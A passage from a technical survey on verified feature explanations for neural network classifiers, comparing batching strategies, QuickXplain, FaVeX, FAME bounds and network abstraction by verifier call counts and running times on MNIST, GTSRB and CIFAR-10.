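3. If the earlier half fails, apply the whole procedure to it, and then to the later half.

A single feature that fails stays in the explanation. The next table shows the procedure on the example in both orders. "Batch" lists the features each call adds to the free set, and "weight" is the total weight of the free set, including the batch.

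| Call | Lightest first: batch | Weight | Result | Heaviest first: batch | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1, x2, x3, x4 | 4 | free | x8, x7, x6, x5 | 17 | fails |
| 2 | x5, x6, x7, x8 | 21 | fails | x8, x7 | 12 | fails |
| 3 | x5, x6 | 9 | fails | x8 | 7 | keep |
| 4 | x5 | 6 | free | x7 | 5 | free |
| 5 | x6 | 9 | keep | x6 | 8 | keep |
| 6 | x7 | 11 | keep | x5 | 7 | keep |
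| 7 | x8 | 13 | keep | x4, x3 | 7 | fails |
| 8 | | | | x4 | 6 | free |
| 9 | | | | x3 | 7 | keep |
| 10 | | | | x2 | 7 | keep |
| 11 | | | | x1 | 7 | keep |

Both runs end with the same explanation as deletion in the same order, three features in one case and six in the other. This is true in general because the search has already settled every earlier feature when it tests a batch, so the batch passes exactly when deletion would have freed every feature in it. Halving therefore changes only the number of calls, from eight to seven with the good order and from eight to eleven with the bad one.

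### QuickXplain

Junker published QuickXplain in 2004 as a way to find a small set of conflicting constraints in a problem that has too many. Huang and Marques-Silva adapted it to neural networks in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023), but according to Wu, Li and colleagues, that paper's experiments used only the one-at-a-time search, on networks with five features. VeriX+ offers a tighter version of QuickXplain as an alternative to binary search.

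QuickXplain also splits each batch in two and tests the earlier half. If that half passes, QuickXplain frees it and continues with the later half. If the earlier half fails, QuickXplain, unlike binary search, next tests the later half as a whole and, if it passes, frees it before returning to the earlier half. If both halves fail, QuickXplain works through each in turn.

| Call | Lightest first: batch | Weight | Result | Heaviest first: batch | Weight | Result |
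|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1, x2, x3, x4 | 4 | free | x8, x7, x6, x5 | 17 | fails |
| 2 | x5, x6 | 9 | fails | x4, x3, x2, x1 | 4 | free |
| 3 | x7, x8 | 16 | fails | x8, x7 | 16 | fails |
| 4 | x5 | 6 | free | x6, x5 | 9 | fails |
| 5 | x6 | 9 | keep | x8 | 11 | keep |
| 6 | x7 | 11 | keep | x7 | 9 | keep |
| 7 | x8 | 13 | keep | x6 | 7 | fails |
| 8 | | | | x5 | 6 | free |
| 9 | | | | x6 | 9 | keep |

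With the lightest features first, QuickXplain needs seven calls and keeps three features, like halving. With the heaviest first, it needs nine calls and still keeps three. Its second call frees the four lightest features before x7 can use up most of the available weight, which largely offsets the effect of the bad order.

Testing the later half early can also produce a larger explanation than deletion does. Suppose five features have weights 3, 2, 2, 5 and 1, in that order, and the limit is again 6.5. Deletion frees the features with weights 3, 2 and 1 and keeps the other two. QuickXplain splits the list after the third feature. The first three features have a total weight of 7 and fail the test, while the last two have a total weight of 6 and pass. Once those two are free, freeing any other feature would exceed the limit, so QuickXplain keeps three.

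### Queries whose answer is already available

Calls 3 and 5 of the lightest-first halving run are the same query. Call 3 shows that x1 to x6 can't all be free. Call 4 frees x5, and call 5 then tests x6 with x1 to x5 already free, so it checks again whether x1 to x6 can all be free. The algorithm repeats a query like this whenever a batch fails, its earlier half passes, and the algorithm then tests the later half.

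The published pseudocode of both VeriX+ algorithms contains this repetition. Halving can repeat a query on a later half of any size. QuickXplain splits a later half of more than one feature without testing it whole, so it repeats a query only when a single feature is left. Each of the four traces above contains one repeated query, so storing results would reduce the counts from 7 and 11 to 6 and 10 for halving, and from 7 and 9 to 6 and 8 for QuickXplain.

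Looking for failed subsets as well as exact repeats can avoid more verifier calls. Suppose there are two features, and the test fails when only the earlier one is free but passes when only the later one is free. QuickXplain frees the later one and then tests the earlier one again with both free. No previous call tested that exact set, but it contains a set that failed, so it must fail too.

If a query times out, the unknown result implies nothing about larger sets. But an identical query with the same time limit will probably time out again, so it makes sense to store unknown results for exact repeats.

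### Call counts

Deletion always takes m calls. For halving, the best case is two calls, when both halves of the input pass. In the worst case the earlier half fails at every split, and Wu, Li and colleagues give a recurrence for the number of calls K(m):

$$K(2m) = 2K(m) + 1, \qquad K(2m+1) = K(m+1) + K(m) + 1,$$

with K(2) = 2 and K(3) = 4. When m doubles, K(m) + 1 doubles as well. Starting from K(2) + 1 = 3, this gives K(m) = 1.5m − 1 whenever m is a power of two. Starting from K(3) + 1 = 5, it gives about 1.67m for 3, 6, 12 and so on. Other values lie between these, and for m = 784 the recurrence gives 1,295 calls.

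They say the worst case occurs when every feature has to stay, but the heaviest-first run above also took 11 calls, the maximum for eight features, even though it freed two of them.

QuickXplain takes ⌊log₂ m⌋ + 1 calls when every feature can be free, which is ten calls for 784 features. When every feature has to stay, it takes 2(m − 1) calls, because each of the m − 1 splits takes two. Wu, Li and colleagues call this the worst case, but the two-feature example above takes three calls instead of the two this formula gives. If many such pairs occur, the total can approach 2.5m. The maximum is 2(m − 1) if the program skips every query that contains a failed set.

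These formulas ignore how many features have to stay, and that number, k, matters most. For QuickXplain with stored results, every batch it splits contains a feature that has to stay (unless all of them can be free). It takes at most k − 1 splits to separate k features from one another, and then log₂(m/k) splits for each to isolate it. Each split costs at most two calls, so the total is at most

$$2k \log_2 (m/k) + 2k - 2$$

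when m and k are powers of two. The bound usually quoted for Junker's original algorithm has the same form, 2k log₂(m/k) + 2k.

The same reasoning works for halving. If the earlier half of a batch contains the feature that has to stay, the test of that half fails. The algorithm then splits the later half without testing it whole, so freeing it takes two more calls. That makes three calls for most of the narrowing steps, and for k up to m/4 the total comes to at most

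$$3k \log_2 (m/k) - 1.$$

### How many kept pixels make batching pointless

For a digit image with 784 pixels, whether batching saves calls depends on where the kept pixels fall in the order. In the worst case, the methods stop saving calls once 75 to 90 pixels, about a tenth of the image, must be kept. The exact threshold depends on the method and whether it stores results. Below that threshold, batching saves calls in any order.

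In the most favorable arrangement, all the kept pixels come last in the order. Halving then needs fewer calls than deletion for up to about 470 kept pixels, and QuickXplain for up to 392. Binary search with restarts needs fewer only up to about 145, because it starts a new search for every kept pixel, even when kept pixels are next to each other. If the kept pixels are placed randomly in the order, halving needs fewer calls than deletion only up to about 150 kept pixels, or 19% of the image.

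The next table gives call counts reported by Wu, Li and colleagues, which show how close real orders come to the favorable case. The VeriX+ columns and the Huang and Marques-Silva column use the VeriX+ order, and both methods keep the same number of pixels. The dichotomic search column uses the older sensitivity order. Deletion would take 784 calls on the digit networks and 1,024 on the others.

| Network | Kept, VeriX+ QuickXplain | Calls, VeriX+ QuickXplain | Calls, Huang and Marques-Silva | Kept, dichotomic search | Calls, dichotomic search |
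|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 167.8 | 437.0 | 577.4 | 175.9 | 1,203.4 |
| MNIST-CNN | 82.4 | 211.0 | 280.5 | 85.7 | 556.7 |
| GTSRB-FC | 251.6 | 511.2 | 761.3 | 464.3 | 3,825.6 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 275.1 | 559.3 | 832.7 | 479.2 | 4,040.3 |
| CIFAR10-FC | 378.9 | 764.7 | 1,142.2 | 464.7 | 3,911.5 |
| CIFAR10-CNN | 488.6 | 984.9 | 1,471.9 | 609.3 | 5,218.9 |

On the four networks for color images, VeriX+ uses two calls per kept pixel plus seven to nine more calls, almost exactly what QuickXplain would need if all the kept pixels came last. The pixel order seems to work much like the lightest-first order in the example, where the available weight runs out at one point and hardly anything fits afterward. On digits, VeriX+ takes about 2.6 calls per kept pixel, so the kept pixels are more scattered through the order.

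The version by Huang and Marques-Silva uses about three calls per kept pixel on color images. It retests a single feature after that feature has failed as half of a pair, and VeriX+ skips this test. Dichotomic search takes between 6.5 and 8.6 calls per kept pixel. On traffic signs, some of its calls come from a longer explanation, but most come from the restarts. It uses fewer calls than deletion only on MNIST-CNN, where about 86 pixels are kept.

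CIFAR10-CNN is close to the limit even for QuickXplain. With almost half of the pixels kept, it saves 39 calls out of 1,024.

### Why the time falls further than the number of calls

The running times in VeriX+ improve much more than you would expect from these counts. The next table gives the average seconds per explanation. All three columns use the VeriX+ order and sorted rival classes.

| Network | One at a time | Halving | QuickXplain |
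|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 70.6 | 28.4 | 32.2 |
| MNIST-CNN | 295.8 | 42.0 | 47.4 |
| GTSRB-FC | 437.7 | 149.7 | 196.1 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 1,430.8 | 251.0 | 330.1 |
| CIFAR10-FC | 354.9 | 238.8 | 316.9 |
| CIFAR10-CNN | 1,152.8 | 371.1 | 482.2 |

On GTSRB-CNN, halving is 5.7 times as fast as deletion. The explanation has 355.8 pixels, so if nearly all of them come last in the order, halving should need about 550 calls, roughly half as many as deletion. The rest of the speedup probably comes from needing fewer proofs, since each proof takes nine solver runs and a counterexample may take one. Deletion needs 668 proofs for this image, or about 6,000 solver runs, while halving can free the same pixels with perhaps ten proofs. Most of halving's remaining calls end in counterexamples.

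On color images, halving takes 75% to 77% as long as QuickXplain. If the kept pixels come last, halving should need about 1.5 calls for each kept pixel and QuickXplain two, so halving should take about 75% as long.

On GTSRB-CNN with the older sensitivity order, QuickXplain took 18% longer than halving (466.4 seconds against 394.0) but produced explanations 11% smaller (506.0 pixels against 569.0). With the better order, the explanations are almost the same size, at 355.3 pixels for QuickXplain and 355.8 for halving. If few removable pixels come late in the order, testing the later half early makes little difference. Halving with the better order is also faster than QuickXplain with the older one and produces smaller explanations, so improving the order helps more than switching to QuickXplain. QuickXplain remains a useful safeguard when nobody knows whether the order is good.

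Wu, Li and colleagues also tried transformers. One classified film reviews of more than 500 tokens as positive or negative. With the sensitivity order, explanations kept only 20 tokens on average, and halving reduced the time from 161.2 to 30.6 seconds. For the aircraft-taxiing system TaxiNet, explanations kept 150.2 pixels on average, and halving reduced the time only from 749.2 to 661.6 seconds. The researchers don't explain the small gain. Both systems have a single output, so the nine-run proofs can't be the reason for the difference. The kept pixels may have been more scattered than the kept tokens.

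### Deletion against halving on one verifier

De Palma and colleagues ran deletion and halving with the same verifier, settings and order. Their verifier checks all rival classes together. In the next table, "share kept" is the fraction of the image's pixels in the explanation, out of 784 for digits and 1,024 for color images. It includes pixels that the verifier left unknown. The rows run from the smallest share to the largest.

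| Network and dataset | Share kept | Deletion (s) | Halving (s) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC, 20 ReLUs, MNIST | 9% | 182.6 | 65.2 | −64% |
| FC, 100 ReLUs, MNIST | 11% | 243.4 | 146.5 | −40% |
| FC, 100 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 468.2 | 197.6 | −58% |
| FC, 100 ReLUs, GTSRB | 28% | 688.2 | 476.6 | −31% |
| CNN-3, MNIST | 32% | 1,164.9 | 1,026.7 | −12% |
| FC, 20 ReLUs, GTSRB | 34% | 518.3 | 345.5 | −33% |
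| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 45% | 1,288.0 | 1,367.3 | +6% |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 58% | 7,979.6 | 9,165.1 | +15% |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 72% | 6,868.5 | 8,284.1 | +21% |

Halving does better in every row where the explanation covers about a third of the image or less, and worse in every row where it covers 45% or more. This fits the call counts, which put the limit between 10% and 60% of the pixels, depending on the order. Network size alone doesn't determine which method does better, since halving still does better on CNN-3 with digits. But the largest network also has the largest explanations, so the table can't fully separate the effect of network size from that of explanation size.

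On large networks, verifier calls can also time out. With a limit of 60 seconds per call, as on CNN-3 and CNN-7, testing a batch can take the full minute without returning an answer, and the search then has to split the batch anyway.

### FaVeX's switch to single features

FaVeX changes halving in two ways to limit these losses. It gives a batch call only a tenth of the normal time limit, which is six seconds instead of 60 on the convolutional networks. If the verifier hasn't found a proof by then, the search splits the batch as it would after a counterexample. This can't make the explanation insufficient, because FaVeX still frees features only with a proof. Stopping too early adds a few calls on smaller batches.

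FaVeX also stops using batches the first time a single feature fails or times out, and tests all the remaining features one by one. De Palma and colleagues observed that long runs of removable features become much rarer after that point, so further batch calls would mostly fail.

If every call ends in an answer, this amounts to a single binary search for the first feature that has to stay, followed by deletion. Every batch made up only of earlier features passes, so the search makes at most about 20 calls on a digit image before the switch and never uses many more calls than deletion. Halving without the switch could use 500 more than deletion. But a batch can also fail because its call ran out of time after six seconds, and the search may then split several batches that a longer call would have freed.

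In the example, FaVeX tests all eight features together before splitting them. With the lightest features first, it takes eight calls, or nine without the switch to one-by-one testing. With the heaviest first, x8 fails at the fourth call. FaVeX then tests the other seven features one by one, for a total of 11 calls, or 15 without the switch.

The drawback is that one early failure ends batching for the whole run, even if hundreds of removable features follow. How often this happens depends on the order in which features are tested. De Palma and colleagues compared the full system with a version that lacked only the switch and still reused earlier solver work. With the orders they used, the switch saved time on all nine combinations of network and dataset.

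| Network and dataset | Without the switch (s) | With the switch (s) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC, 20 ReLUs, MNIST | 26.0 | 21.2 | 18% |
| FC, 20 ReLUs, GTSRB | 56.3 | 26.1 | 54% |
| FC, 100 ReLUs, MNIST | 58.3 | 48.2 | 17% |
| FC, 100 ReLUs, GTSRB | 55.4 | 30.5 | 45% |
| FC, 100 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 25.1 | 13.9 | 45% |
| CNN-3, MNIST | 727.9 | 612.8 | 16% |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 1,334.0 | 1,150.8 | 14% |
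| CNN-7, MNIST | 5,406.7 | 4,446.5 | 18% |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 8,304.5 | 6,533.0 | 21% |

Some of the saving may come from reusing the previous search result rather than from making fewer calls. FaVeX looks for a new counterexample near that result by varying only the features it has just added, so the search space is smallest when it has added only one.

On CNN-7 with CIFAR-10, the full system takes 6,533 seconds, 5% less than the 6,869 seconds plain deletion takes. The explanation keeps 72% of the pixels, so few pixels can share a successful batch, and most of the remaining time goes into calls on single features.

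## Settling features with cheaper checks before the exact verifier

Each verifier call on a single feature can turn into a full branch-and-bound search, but many features don't need one. A feature has to stay in the explanation if any method finds a counterexample, and it can be free if even a rough method proves that none exists. The exact verifier is only necessary for the features that neither check settles.

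Within a call, the verifier already runs quick checks first, computing a bound and trying a few inputs before it splits any ReLU. The methods below add information that a single call doesn't have, such as a point from an earlier search or bounds that cover hundreds of features together. A check that fails to settle the question still takes time. If a check takes $s$ seconds and settles the question with probability $p$, and a full call takes $t$ seconds on average, running the check first saves time on average when $s < pt$.

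### Looking for counterexamples near the last one

Suppose the features in $A$ are free and the verifier has just found a counterexample with feature $j$ free as well, so that $j$ has to stay. Bassan and Katz use that counterexample to settle other features, in what they call a local-singleton search:

1. Put $j$ back to its original value and hold the features in $A$ at their values in the counterexample.
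2. For each feature $i$ that is still unsettled, ask the verifier whether changing $i$ alone, from this point, can alter the decision.
3. If it can, keep $i$.

Each query has one free feature, so it is quick. Bassan and Katz expected many queries to succeed because they assumed that misclassified inputs lie close together.

When a query succeeds, the verifier has found an input that differs from the original only in $i$ and the features in $A$ and gets a different decision. A full call on $i$ searches for the same kind of input, so keeping $i$ is correct. A failed query has covered only one setting of the features in $A$, while a proof has to cover all of them, so $i$ stays unsettled and gets a full call later.

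In the eight-feature example, the pass starts with the lightest features and frees x1 to x5, but the verifier finds a counterexample when x6 is freed too. Suppose this counterexample sets all six features to 0. Setting x6 back to 1 gives a score of 0.5, and lowering either x7 or x8 then pushes the score below 0, so two short queries replace the last two full verifier calls.

When the pass tries the heaviest features first, it keeps x8, frees x7 and then fails to free x6. Suppose the verifier returns a counterexample with x7 = 0.2 and x6 = 0, which lowers the score by 4 + 3 to −0.5. Setting x6 back to 1 raises the score to 2.5. Lowering x5 then takes away only 2, so the decision holds and the query fails to show that x5 has to stay. It does have to stay, because x5 and x7 together weigh 7, more than the original score of 6.5. The same query would have succeeded if the counterexample had set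 x7 to 0. Bassan and Katz suggest letting the free features move a little around their values in the counterexample, and letting x7 move by 0.2 would be enough here.

Step 1 matters because the published pseudocode, read literally, leaves $j$ at its value in the counterexample. The decision has already changed before $i$ moves, so every query succeeds and the algorithm keeps every remaining feature. The result would still be sufficient, but it could be far from minimal.

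The method can also require many short queries. An image with 784 pixels needs 306,936 of them if every full call fails and no short query succeeds, so the method depends on a reasonable share of successes.

FaVeX uses a similar idea without calling the verifier. An adversarial attack starts from some input, computes how the predicted class's lead changes with each free feature, and moves the features step by step in the direction that lowers the lead. De Palma and colleagues start the attack for a new feature from the point where the previous attack ended, and vary only the new feature, from 128 starting points in parallel. The old end point is a good place to start even if the previous attack failed, because that attack has already moved the free features to reduce the lead.

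A successful attack can be confirmed with one evaluation of the network. The point it finds is a counterexample if it lies in the allowed region, has every kept feature at its original value, and changes the network's prediction. A failed attack doesn't rule out a counterexample, even along the single feature it varied, because the attack follows gradients and can miss one. In a batch call, the attack varies all the newly added features together, so a success shows only that they can't all be free at once.

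On traffic signs with the fully connected network of 100 ReLUs, adding the attack to a version without the switch to single features cut the average time per explanation from 275.47 to 55.40 seconds. Explanations on this network keep about 290 of the 1,024 pixels, and the search needs a counterexample for each pixel kept, so the attack can replace many failing verifier calls. It would probably save less time on a network where most calls end in proofs.

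### The first evaluation, and its choice of images

Bassan and Katz tested their speed-ups on a digit classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons, and 10 outputs. They compared their system with the method of Ignatiev and colleagues, which they reimplemented because the original code was unavailable. Both used the Marabou verifier, tried features in the order given by LIME, and had one processor core and one hour for each image.

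Their system settled 40.4% more features on average than the baseline, and its explanations were 9.7% smaller at the end of the hour. It timed out on 10% fewer images, but only 16% of the digit runs finished. These figures are now mainly of historical interest.

Switching off one speed-up at a time showed that each of the three helped on both measures. Local-singleton search contributed most to settling features, and binary search contributed most to shrinking explanations. The third speed-up uses small contrastive sets to skip calls.

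The choice of images affects these results. Bassan and Katz used the 100 images on which the network was least confident, measured by the winning class's margin over the runner-up. They argued that people most need an explanation when a decision is unclear, and they wanted larger explanations to experiment on.

Raising the threshold in the eight-feature example from 14.5 to 18.5 shows the effect by lowering the original score from 6.5 to 2.5. Every explanation then needs at least six features instead of three, and changing x6, x7 or x8 alone alters the decision, where previously only x8 could. Unconfident images therefore have long explanations and many easy counterexamples. This favors local-singleton search and leaves fewer large groups for binary search to free, so the speed-ups could rank differently on confident images.

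Their second dataset, Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, fits this pattern. A network of the same shape was less accurate on it, and every run finished, taking 141 seconds on average. Bassan and Katz say that the less accurate network tended to produce larger explanations in less time.

Both of them later worked on *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for the opposite task, freeing features with little computation. The paper describes the earlier system as significantly slower than VeriX+.

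### Freeing a batch from one set of linear bounds

FAME (Formal Abstract Minimal Explanation) relies on the fact that bound propagation gives more than a yes or a no. CROWN bounds each rival's lead over the predicted class by a linear function of the input, and the coefficients show how much each feature could contribute to a change of decision. For a rival class $r$ the bound has the form

$$f_r(x) - f_c(x) \;\le\; -b_r + \sum_j w_{r,j}\,(x_j - v_j).$$

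The number $b_r$ is the lead over $r$ that the bound guarantees at the original input. One can treat it as a budget. If feature $j$ may range from $l_j$ to $u_j$, the most it can take from this budget is

$$q_{r,j} = \max_{l_j \le x_j \le u_j} w_{r,j}\,(x_j - v_j).$$

Features that keep their values take nothing. The whole set $A$ can therefore be free if

$$\sum_{j \in A} q_{r,j} < b_r \quad \text{for every rival } r.$$

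Boumazouza and colleagues also accept equality, which would allow a tie between two classes. The condition covers all the features in $A$ together, so it doesn't free both x6 and x7 just because each passes alone. It is sufficient but not necessary, since the sum may exceed a budget only because the bound is too loose.

The eight-feature example has one rival and a budget of 6.5, and freeing a feature uses an amount of the budget equal to its weight. Adding features in order of increasing weight frees x1 to x5 after a single bound computation, whereas deletion makes eight verifier calls. The bound is exact here because the score is linear.

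With one rival class, starting with the features that use the least of the margin always frees as many as the bound permits. With several rivals, a feature can use little of one margin and much of another, and finding the largest set becomes an NP-hard knapsack problem. FAME instead calculates the fraction of each margin that a feature would use and scores the feature by the largest fraction. It then adds the feature with the lowest score.

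Boumazouza and colleagues illustrate this with budgets of 10 and 20 and three features that use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of them. The largest fractions of either budget that the features use are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, so the third feature goes first. The first feature also fits, bringing the totals to 5 and 11. Adding the second would raise the first total to 12, which exceeds the budget of 10.

In the paper's experiments, a single round of this selection took about a tenth of the time of an exact knapsack solver but left explanations 6 to 9 features larger. Over repeated rounds, the two methods' explanations differed by at most 5 features in size. The simple selection did slightly better on the digit networks, because choosing the largest set in one round doesn't always lead to the largest set overall.

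### Bounds that hold for any m features

The bounds depend on the region over which CROWN computes them. If all 784 pixels may vary, the ranges inside the network can become so wide that some $b_r$ is negative, and then not even the empty set passes. Earlier methods avoid this by using the order, since they let only the first few features vary. FAME limits how many features vary, without saying which. With $A$ already free, it computes bounds over

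$$D_A^m = \{x \in D : x \text{ differs from } v \text{ in at most } m \text{ features outside } A\}.$$

This makes the ranges narrower from the first layer on. If a neuron adds up the eight features with the weights from the example, the sum can drop by as much as 21 when every feature may fall from 1 to 0. When at most two may fall, it can drop by at most 12, whichever two they are. The bounds hold for every choice of $m$ features, so FAME can compute the bounds before choosing the features.

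Each round starts with the current free set $A$.

1. For each $m$ from 1 up to the number of remaining features, compute the bounds over $D_A^m$ and select up to $m$ features that fit the budgets.
2. Add the largest of the selected sets to $A$.
3. Repeat until no $m$ yields a new feature.

Later rounds can free features that earlier ones couldn't. Once 300 features are free, letting those 300 and any ten others vary gives a much smaller region than letting any 310 vary, so the bounds are usually tighter. The free features still vary, so their contributions must also count towards the budgets.

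The selection also has to stop at $m$ features, because the bounds cover at most $m$. The published pseudocode can add a feature when the set already has $m$, which leaves $m + 1$, so an implementation needs to check that the set has fewer than $m$ features before adding another.

After the last round, FAME uses CROWN to test the remaining features one at a time, so the order of these tests still matters. The resulting explanation is sufficient for the real network, and CROWN can't free any other single feature. Boumazouza and colleagues call it an abstract minimal explanation. It may still contain features that an exact verifier would free.

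Their appendix gives an example where testing single features misses a pair that passes only together. That example requires negative costs, but the costs defined above are never negative. As long as the bounds stay the same, adding a feature never frees up any budget, so if no single feature fits, no group does either.

Doing without an order in the batch phase doesn't guarantee a small explanation. Recall the four features a, b1, b2 and b3 with the score

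$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} \bigl( \max(a, b_i) + 0.1\, b_i \bigr) - 2.4,$$

where ranking by single-feature effect frees a and has to keep all three b's. A linear bound has to replace each maximum with something simpler. Since max(a, b) is at least b, one valid bound on the score is 1.1(b1 + b2 + b3) − 2.4. Under this bound a costs nothing and each b costs 1.1, more than the budget of 0.9, so FAME would also free a and keep three features. Since max(a, b) is also at least a, another valid bound is 3a + 0.1(b1 + b2 + b3) − 2.4. This one makes the b's cheap, and FAME would free all three and keep only a. Both bounds are correct, and the choice between them determines whether the explanation has three features or one.

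### The distance to a minimal explanation

An abstract minimal explanation may be too large. Boumazouza and colleagues define its distance to minimality as the number of its features that the closest true minimal explanation lacks. To bound this number without an exact verifier, they use attacks again. For each feature $i$ in the explanation, they run an attack to try to change the decision with $A$ and $i$ free. Their experiments used the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step that moves every free feature in the direction most likely to change the decision.

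If the attack succeeds, $i$ has to stay in every explanation contained in the current one. Such an explanation leaves all of $A$ free, and freeing $i$ as well would allow the counterexample. The attacks on different features are independent, so they can run in parallel, and one can keep at once all the features whose attacks succeed. The features whose attacks fail are candidates for removal, and the distance can't exceed their number. VeriX+ can then check the candidates with Marabou to produce a true minimal explanation.

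The measure compares the explanation with the minimal ones inside it, which may not include the smallest explanation overall. The six-feature explanation from the first section, {x1, x2, x3, x5, x6, x8}, is minimal, so its distance is 0, although three features would be enough.

The next table gives average explanation sizes and running times on four small networks, with ε at 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. The two fully connected networks have two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Boumazouza and colleagues ran the experiments on an Apple M2 Pro and left out images on which no allowed change alters the decision. "Kept" is the number of features in the explanation, and the time in the last column covers all the steps.

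| Network | VeriX+: kept | Time (s) | FAME: kept | Time (s) | Candidates after attacks | Kept after exact step | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280.2 | 13.9 | 225.1 | 8.8 | 44.2 | 224.4 | 13.7 |
| MNIST-CNN | 159.8 | 56.7 | 122.1 | 5.6 | 104.1 | 113.5 | 33.8 |
| GTSRB-FC | 313.4 | 56.2 | 332.7 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 332.7 | 9.3 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338.3 | 185.0 | 322.4 | 7.4 | 219.6 | 322.4 | 138.1 |

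FAME without the exact step is faster than VeriX+ on all four networks, by a factor of 25 on GTSRB-CNN. Its explanations are also smaller on three of them, although they are not guaranteed to be minimal. On GTSRB-FC they are 6% larger, so the paper's claim that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations is too strong. Still, FAME's method of selecting features apparently often works better than the order in which VeriX+ processes them.

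In the same row, explanations on GTSRB-FC averaged 243.2 features after a single round but 332.7 after repeated rounds. Later rounds can only free more features, so the two averages can't come from the same procedure on the same images. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The exact step removed far fewer features than the candidate counts allowed. On MNIST-FC, it removed fewer than one of 44 candidates on average, and on MNIST-CNN about 9 of 104. On GTSRB-CNN, it took about 130 seconds and removed none of 220. Unless some of Marabou's calls timed out, all of those features had to stay in the explanation, and a stronger attack could have settled many of them much sooner. Failed attacks account for most of the time on that network, and loose bounds add very little.

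Boumazouza and colleagues also tested a residual network for CIFAR-10 with five convolutional layers and ε = 2/255, on a server graphics card. VeriX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, because the bounds over a deep network were too loose. Repeated rounds freed 476.4 pixels and took 32 minutes. They report 240.8 free pixels for the full procedure, which is again puzzling because it adds a step that can only free more. By either figure, more than half of the image stays in the explanation, and no exact verifier has established how many of those pixels are necessary.

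### Proving sufficiency on a smaller network

FAME keeps the original network and uses a rougher bound, while *Explaining, Fast and Slow* shrinks the network through abstraction and refinement, a technique long used in software and hardware verification. The smaller network's output must contain every output of the original, so it produces a range for each score instead of a single number.

To build the smaller network, one selects neurons in a layer and computes each one's output range over the allowed region. One then deletes these neurons and adds their possible contributions to the next layer's biases, which become ranges. Neurons whose outputs hardly vary are good choices because they add little uncertainty. The ranges are valid only for the current region, so every new query needs its own smaller network.

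The toy network from the first section computes y = −ReLU(p + q) − ReLU(−p − q), with p and q between −2 and 2. The first ReLU outputs between 0 and 4, so deleting it leaves −ReLU(−p − q) plus an unknown amount between −4 and 0. This sum is never below −8. Every output of the original network lies within the smaller network's range, so this proves that the original y also stays above −9.

The output y always stays above −5, but the smaller network can't be used to prove it. At p = q = −2, the smaller network's output ranges from −8 to −4, which looks like a counterexample. The original network outputs −4 on the same input, so the counterexample is spurious.

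The same reasoning applies to class scores when computing explanations. If, in the smaller network, the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the decision also holds in the original network. If the ranges overlap, the decision may still hold in the original, because its scores may be far apart.

1. Build a network that keeps a fraction ρ of the neurons and test whether the feature can be free.
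2. If the verifier finds a proof, free the feature.
3. Otherwise, run the counterexample through the original network. If the decision changes, keep the feature.
4. If it doesn't change, restore some of the deleted neurons and try again.

The smaller network can show either that a feature can be left out of the explanation or that it must stay, since its counterexamples sometimes also hold for the original network. The experiments started at ρ = 10% and added 10% at each refinement until the original network was restored. Queries get harder as more features are freed, so the search for each new feature starts from the last network size that was large enough for a proof, rather than from the coarsest network.

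If every query on the original network ends in a correct answer, the search gives the same explanation as a plain pass in the same order. The current set is sufficient at every stage, so a user can stop early. In practice, the final explanation may not be minimal, because the verifier in the experiments, CORA, encloses the possible outputs without computing them exactly. Even at ρ = 100%, it may find neither a proof nor a real counterexample, and an unnecessary feature can then stay in the explanation.

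The experiments compared this search with a plain pass on the full network, and both used the sensitivity order. The first two time columns give the average time per explanation. The last two columns show how many pixels were left when both methods had to stop at a time limit.

| Dataset | Hidden layers | ε | Full network (s) | Smaller networks (s) | Time limit (s) | Kept, full | Kept, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
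| MNIST | 7 fully connected, sigmoid | 0.01 | 207.8 | 122.0 | 100 | 408.7 | 204.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected, ReLU | 0.001 | 1,838.2 | 1,180.5 | 1,000 | 448.7 | 308.2 |
| GTSRB | 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected, sigmoid | 0.01 | 23,504 | 10,235 | 10,000 | 502.4 | 230.6 |

The time fell by 41% on digits, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on traffic signs, where an explanation still took almost three hours. Traffic signs probably gained most because network size affected query time most there. A traffic-sign query took 1.9 seconds on average at ρ = 10% and 15.7 seconds at 90%. A CIFAR-10 query took 0.35 and 0.93 seconds at the same settings, with hardly any increase beyond ρ = 50%.

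On digits, a single fixed network size works less well than a search that changes the size as it goes. At the 100-second limit, the search left 204 pixels, while the best fixed size, 50% of the neurons, left 286. Networks with 10% of the neurons left 507 because too little could be proved with them, and networks with 90% left 373 because they were slow. On CIFAR-10, however, a fixed 90% left 310.6 pixels, almost the same as the full method's 308.2, so removing a tenth of the neurons accounts for nearly all of the gain. This is possibly because many ReLUs always output 0 at such a small ε, and deleting those loses nothing.

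Two of the three main networks use sigmoid neurons, whose output levels off near 0 and 1 for large inputs. Many of these neurons' outputs hardly vary over a small region, so they are easy to delete. ReLU networks seem to benefit less. With the same 1,000-second limit on CIFAR-10, the method made explanations 46% smaller on a sigmoid network and 31% smaller on the ReLU one. For the other two networks, the reduction fell from 50% with sigmoid to 14% with ReLU on digits, and from 54% to 17% on traffic signs, although the ReLU versions also had shorter time limits. Among three CIFAR-10 networks of increasing size, the time saved stayed between 25% and 29%, which suggests that network size has little effect on the method's advantage.

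## Grouping features into bundles

The methods so far settle every feature separately in the end, which means hundreds of decisions for an image. To reduce that number, Bassan and Katz partition the features in advance into groups, called bundles, and keep or free each bundle as a whole. For example, dividing a 784-pixel image into 49 squares of 16 pixels reduces a plain pass from 784 verifier calls to 49. The drawback is that if even one pixel in a bundle is necessary, the whole bundle stays in the explanation.

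### What a bundle explanation guarantees

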